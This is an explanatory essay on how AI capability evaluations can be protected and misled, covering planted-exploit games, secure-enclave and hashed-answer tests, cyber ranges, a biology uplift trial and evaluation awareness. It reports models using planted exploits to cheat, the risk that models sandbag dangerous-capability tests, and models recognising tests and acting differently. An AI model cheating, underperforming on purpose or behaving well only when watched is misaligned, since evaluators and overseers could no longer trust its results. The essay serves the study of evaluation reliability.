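In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) instead kept the tasks solvable. They added a simulated file system to a collection of text games and planted opportunities to cheat in it. In single-player games, the model could open a file containing the solution or exploit a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, it could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. The software records every action, so it can flag any use of a planted exploit without a human or AI judge.

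Across 12 models and 21 games, models used a planted exploit in an average of 17.2% of runs of three games in a row. The rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In separate experiments with five of the models, explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Most of the five cheated more as the games got harder, which suggests that impossible tasks could exaggerate how often a model cheats on ordinary ones.

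The flags are reliable only for the exploits Roth and colleagues planted, and a model that avoids one kind may use another. For example, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but tried to alter what the opponent saw in only 5.7%. A flag can also mislead, because opening the solution file counts as cheating even if the model was only exploring and didn't use what it read.

Roth and colleagues also report how often each model won the games in which it didn't cheat. This win rate would overstate a model's skill if the model cheated mostly on hard games, because the remaining games would be easier than average. METR had a related problem when it left out GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts and lost its data on several long tasks.

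### Keeping questions and answers secret

Cryptography can also protect a test without changing its tasks. Evaluators of a commercial model have usually had to send their questions to the developer, who could then use them in training, or ask for a copy of the model, which the developer could lose control of. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a trial at Google DeepMind that avoided both risks (*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The evaluation ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read.

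*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how such an evaluation works. One party rents the enclave but has no special power over it except to turn it off. The enclave produces a signed hash of its software, which lets the parties confirm that it is running what they agreed on. The developer uploads the model, the evaluator uploads the questions, and both review and approve the code, redacting any parts they want to keep private.

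OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the trial in more detail. AVERI, an outside evaluator, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased questions from the benchmarking group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it on unreleased questions of its own. Anthropic and Britain's AISI had tried the same software in 2024, but only with a public model and public questions, so neither side had anything confidential to protect.

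If the hardware and software work as intended, the developer never sees the questions or the model's responses, and the evaluator never sees the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. This stops the evaluation itself from leaking the questions, but it doesn't help if they leaked earlier, and it wouldn't prevent a model from exploiting a carelessly written scorer inside the enclave.

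The enclave also can't improve the questions. If someone ran the flawed SWE-bench problems in one, the tests would still reject correct fixes. Secrecy may make such flaws harder to find, because outside experts can't read the questions to check them.

A private test also requires readers to trust the reported score. Zero-knowledge scoring, the approach behind P4Bench, is meant to remove that need. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The evaluator first publishes a hash of the answer key and, after the test, publishes the score with a proof that it follows from the submitted answers and the hashed key.

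The evaluator has to add a long random string to the key before hashing it, so that nobody can recover a short key by trying every possibility. The hash then reveals nothing useful about the key, and the evaluator can't change the key later or misreport the score without breaking a cryptographic assumption.

Scores still reveal some information about the answers. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a developer can submit answers as often as it likes. It submits one set of answers, then changes one answer and resubmits. If the score falls, the original answer was right, and if it rises, the new one is. If the score stays the same, both are wrong, and trying a third option shows which of the remaining two is correct. The developer can therefore recover the whole answer key with at most 201 submissions, even if every proof is flawless. To prevent this, the evaluator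 has to limit the number of submissions or report less exact scores.

A valid proof also shows only that the evaluator applied the answer key correctly. The key might contain mistakes, or the questions might test something other than what the evaluator claims. For example, a proof that the evaluator calculated a model's BBQ score correctly wouldn't show whether the score reflects bias or poor reasoning.

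An evaluator who wants anyone to be able to run the test has to publish a key. CapBencher withholds part of each answer so that the key reveals less. Suppose the answer to a question is 7. The evaluator could ask models to choose either 1 or 2 and add it to the answer, and could toss a coin to decide whether to put 8 or 9 in the key. Someone who sees an 8 in the key can't tell whether the true answer is 6 or 7.

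A model that can solve every problem but hasn't seen the key will match it only half the time. On 200 questions, its chance of matching 120 or more is about 0.3%, so a score of 60% is strong evidence that the key has leaked into the model's training. This test doesn't depend on any problem being hard to compute, because neither skill nor computing power helps a model predict a fair coin.

The coin tosses can show that a model has seen the key, but not whether the questions test a useful skill. They can also miss cheating by weaker models. A model that solves 40% of the problems should score about 20%. If it has also memorized the key for a random 30% of the questions, it will get all of those right and about 20% of the rest, for a total of about 44%. That is more than double its score without the key, but still below the 50% expected from a perfect model that hasn't seen the key.

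## Does the answer differ for dangerous and for useful capabilities?

Most defences against cheating protect against scores that are too high. This helps buyers, who would otherwise pay for a model that can't do the job. But for someone deciding whether a model is safe to release, a score that is too low is the greater risk.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false pass occurs when a model passes a task without having the skill it tests, and a false fail occurs when a model has the skill but fails. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a skill, and an evaluator can test for it with either of two tasks. Task A is a secure puzzle that models without the skill almost never pass, but it is so unlike the real work that 70% of the skilled models fail it too. Task B is a realistic exercise with a few loopholes, and 10% of the skilled models fail it while 20% of the unskilled ones pass.

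| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled models that pass | 60 | 180 |
| Skilled models that fail | 140 | 20 |
| Unskilled models that pass | about 0 | 160 |
| Unskilled models that fail | about 800 | 640 |
| Chance that a model that passed has the skill | near 100% | 53% |
| Chance that a model that failed has the skill | 15% | 3% |

Before the test, each model has a 20% chance of having the skill. Failing task A lowers that chance only to 15%, because 140 of the 940 models that fail are skilled. Failing task B lowers it to 3%. A model that passes A almost certainly has the skill, while one that passes B is only slightly more likely than not to have it.

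The better task depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If each false fail does harm *M* and each false pass does harm *F*, task A's errors do 140*M* of harm in total and task B's do 20*M* + 160*F*, so task B is better whenever *M* is more than 4/3 of *F*. If the skill is helping people build weapons, *M* is the harm from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards and *F* is the harm from an unnecessary delay, so *M* could be thousands of times larger. If the skill is bookkeeping, *M* is the harm from overlooking a good product and *F* is the harm from buying a bad one. A buyer with several good products to choose from loses little by overlooking one, and should prefer task A.

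The same skill can be useful or dangerous. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that defenders have used recent models to make significant advances in finding software flaws. A security company choosing a model for this work would want few false passes, while a government deciding whether the same model needs safeguards would want few false fails.

The incentive to cheat also reverses for dangerous capabilities. A company wants its model to pass a test of useful skills, but a company that wants to avoid costly safeguards benefits if its model fails a test of dangerous ones. A hardness proof doesn't help here, because any system can lose a security game on purpose.

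A proof alone doesn't guarantee even task A's low false-pass rate. The proof covers only passing without solving the task, and a system might solve the task without the skill the evaluator cares about, as models did when they exploited programming errors on *CryptanalysisBench*. If 5% of the unskilled models can do this, 40 of them pass alongside the 60 skilled ones, and a model that passes has only a 60% chance of having the skill.

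Repeating task A might not reduce its false fails either. Only 17% of skilled models would fail five times in a row if they fail through bad luck, but further attempts won't help if they fail because the puzzle requires something their skill doesn't include.

### Lower and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. Exploiting a software flaw shows that a model can do at least that much, but failing to exploit one doesn't show that it can't, because it might have succeeded with better tools or further training. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have seen the model's best performance.

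Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. The model exploited 71% of the overflows on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Most of the original failures were therefore false fails, meaning the model failed at tasks it was capable of doing.

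Failing task B was good evidence that a model lacked the skill, but that conclusion depended on knowing that only 10% of skilled models fail it. An evaluator can estimate this rate for people by giving the task to known experts. For models, the evaluator usually has no independent way to tell which ones have a dangerous skill, and so has to argue that the rate is low.

If a model still fails a task after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), it is less likely to have a hidden ability to do it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that fine-tuning might work for known kinds of attack, but people can't supply examples of attacks that nobody has discovered.

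Barnett and Thiergart also allow that evaluations could, in principle, show that people can't misuse a current model. For this, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at getting the model to perform, not find everything it could ever do. Evaluators might have an advantage if they can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training, but they lose it if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. Evaluators may also be unable to match a government's hackers. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations are extremely likely to miss important threats. They consider the problem worse for models that act on their own, since a model might use abilities that no evaluator has discovered.

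Occasional successes also matter more for dangerous skills. A bookkeeping program that works one time in 20 is useless, but an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts at that success rate has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten failures in a row give little reassurance, because they are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%.

A developer can respond by adopting safeguards unless the evidence clearly shows they are unnecessary. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the company introduced stricter protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use biological or similar weapons.

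### Hashed answers to hazardous questions

Tests of hazardous knowledge have another problem, which is that publishing the answers would spread the knowledge. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed publishing questions with only the hashes of their answers. The protocol has four steps:

1. Experts write questions and answers, and hash each answer together with its question using a deliberately slow function. Including the question prevents an attacker from preparing one table of hashes to use on every question.
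2. An auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer those they feel confident about, and send back only the hashes.
3. The auditor removes questions that too few experts answered, and questions on which their hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes, and anyone can then test a model by hashing its answers.

The auditor can check that the experts agree without seeing any of their answers. But this only works for questions with one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, because changing a single character of an answer changes its hash. The test can't include questions about why an experiment failed, since a correct explanation could be worded in many ways. A model that identifies the right chemical but writes its name differently will also be marked wrong, which underestimates its ability. In a test of dangerous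 knowledge, that is a more serious error than overestimating it.

As with any hashed target, the answers also have to be hard to guess. Bricman suggests settings that would make each guess take about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. Trying 20,000 compounds would then take two weeks on one core, but 200 minutes on 100 cores. A language model could speed this up by ranking the candidates. If the right answer is among its top 50, a single core will find it in under an hour.

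Bricman acknowledges that the protocol has little defence against this beyond making each guess computationally demanding. He suggests that a model that can find the answer in a few guesses already has some of the knowledge. That seems a fair description of the model, but the hash still helps the attacker. If an unreliable model produces 50 possible answers, the attacker can use the hash to identify the right one.

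A more basic objection is that a representative question may be hazardous even without its answer, because it shows which problems experts consider important. Bricman discusses a related danger, that questions could draw attention to a harmful line of research. He cites a report that one group took up biological weapons only after its enemies had repeatedly expressed concern about how easy the weapons were to make.

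Bricman suggests mixing the sensitive questions with many less sensitive ones, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If 10% of the questions concern serious hazards, a model could score 90% and get all of those wrong, or score 10% and get them all right. Bricman considers these cases extremely unlikely, but less extreme versions could still mislead. Some questions may also be too dangerous to publish however many harmless ones are mixed in, and leaving them out makes the test less representative.

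The protocol also relies on honesty. A developer could run the test privately and falsely report a low score, and a model could hide its knowledge by giving wrong answers.

No developer or government institute appears to have used hashmarks in a published evaluation. Isaac and colleagues tested an alternative, secure enclaves, which hide the questions as well as the answers. They consider hiding the questions particularly important for sensitive tests, such as those for cybersecurity. Because the full answers can stay inside the enclave, the test can also include questions that don't have one exact answer.

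### Attacking a simulated company

Evaluators can test hacking skills more directly by having the model attack a network built for the test, called a cyber range. In "The Last Ones", a range built by AISI, the model has to steal data from a protected database on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the 32 steps of the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the range groups these steps into nine milestones. Evaluators can therefore distinguish a model that almost finishes from one that barely starts, whereas both would score zero if the task were to find a hidden key.

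In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which test individual skills. It finished the range, which requires combining those skills over a long attack, in only 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps on the range, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

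Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial equipment. AISI warned that the model might still be good at such attacks, because it got stuck on the range's ordinary IT systems before reaching the equipment. AISI reported that by May a newer version of the model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, while GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. A safety claim based on the April failure would have been out of date within weeks.

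Both ranges had deliberately planted weaknesses and no active defenders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to success. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model starts with network access but no login credentials for the company's systems, and has to obtain the hash of the administrator's password in the research department's part of the network. The hash is much like the flags in ExploitGym, because it is a secret that the model has to use the tested skill to obtain.

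Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median cost per success | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%, but only under the conditions of the test. An error in the router's configuration let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Making the target infeasible to guess did not block this route. The results are good evidence that the models can take over the network once inside, but they don't show that the models could have got in. AISI plans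 to test the two starting positions, outside and inside the network, separately in the next version.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right for the models' ability on this test network, since better software, a larger budget or human help could all improve their performance. But the results don't set a minimum for how well the models would do against real companies. Although the network's machines had automated protection, no people or AI systems responded to the attack. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation and disabled the models' safeguards.

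Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's security, made the same distinction. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

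Realistic tests like this are slow to replace. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. An evaluator can make a cryptographic puzzle harder in seconds by choosing a longer key, but the harder puzzle would be no more informative about attacks on networks.

### Measuring people in a laboratory

Biology is harder to simulate. A model's instructions may be correct, but the person following them can still contaminate a sample. Hong and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave some of their 153 novices access to language models and the others only the internet. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic material.

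Of the participants with access to models, 5.2% completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group. But none of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues combined the results across tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

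The trial gives little evidence that these models greatly helped novices, but it can't rule out that they more than doubled the chance of success on a typical task. The result for the whole sequence is even less certain because so few people completed it. If models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about 28% of the time. That is a false-fail rate of about 72%, slightly higher than task A's. A realistic test so difficult that almost everyone fails can miss a dangerous capability.

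The trial took place in mid-2025, so it also can't rule out that newer models help more. It measured help for novices, which may differ from the help a trained biologist would get.

### Do models recognise tests?

Even a realistic test can mislead if the model knows it is a test. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model might recognise a test of its hacking skills and deliberately do badly, leading its developer to adopt weaker security than is needed.

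Models sometimes recognise tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned about being tested during an information-retrieval task. It also describes research in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 read transcripts of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and often identified the tests' exact purpose.

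Researchers disagree about which models are best at telling tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looked for this distinction in the internal activity of 15 models and found that it became clearer as models got larger, following a regular mathematical trend. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) instead had 37 models classify conversations as tests or real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5.

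Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making it ten times larger raised it by about 0.07. The two studies may not conflict, because a model's internal activity can contain a distinction that its answers don't reflect. Nayan and colleagues found cases where they could read the distinction from a model's internal activity even though its answers were worse than chance.

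Some models seem to recognise only the format of a test. Nayan and colleagues also used prompts in which a test-like format was equally common in tests and real requests. The best score fell to 0.622, and an instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508, barely better than guessing. This could be a particular problem for cryptographic puzzles, because a request to recover a random key from a game server looks very much like a test. But no published study appears to have compared how easily models recognise puzzles and realistic tasks as tests.

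There is also evidence that models behave differently when a prompt mentions a test. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different framings. According to an AI judge, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. The models seem to have become more cautious whenever the prompt suggested that their answer mattered, so this isn't clear evidence that they behave well only in tests.

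These experiments measured willingness to help, not skill, so they don't show that models deliberately score badly on capability tests. But a refusal usually counts as a failure on those tests, so a model that becomes more cautious when it detects a grader could appear less capable than it is. AISI reduced this risk in Zero Energy by disabling the models' cyber safeguards.

At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes this case and also reports an internal distinction between tests and real use in all six models it examined.
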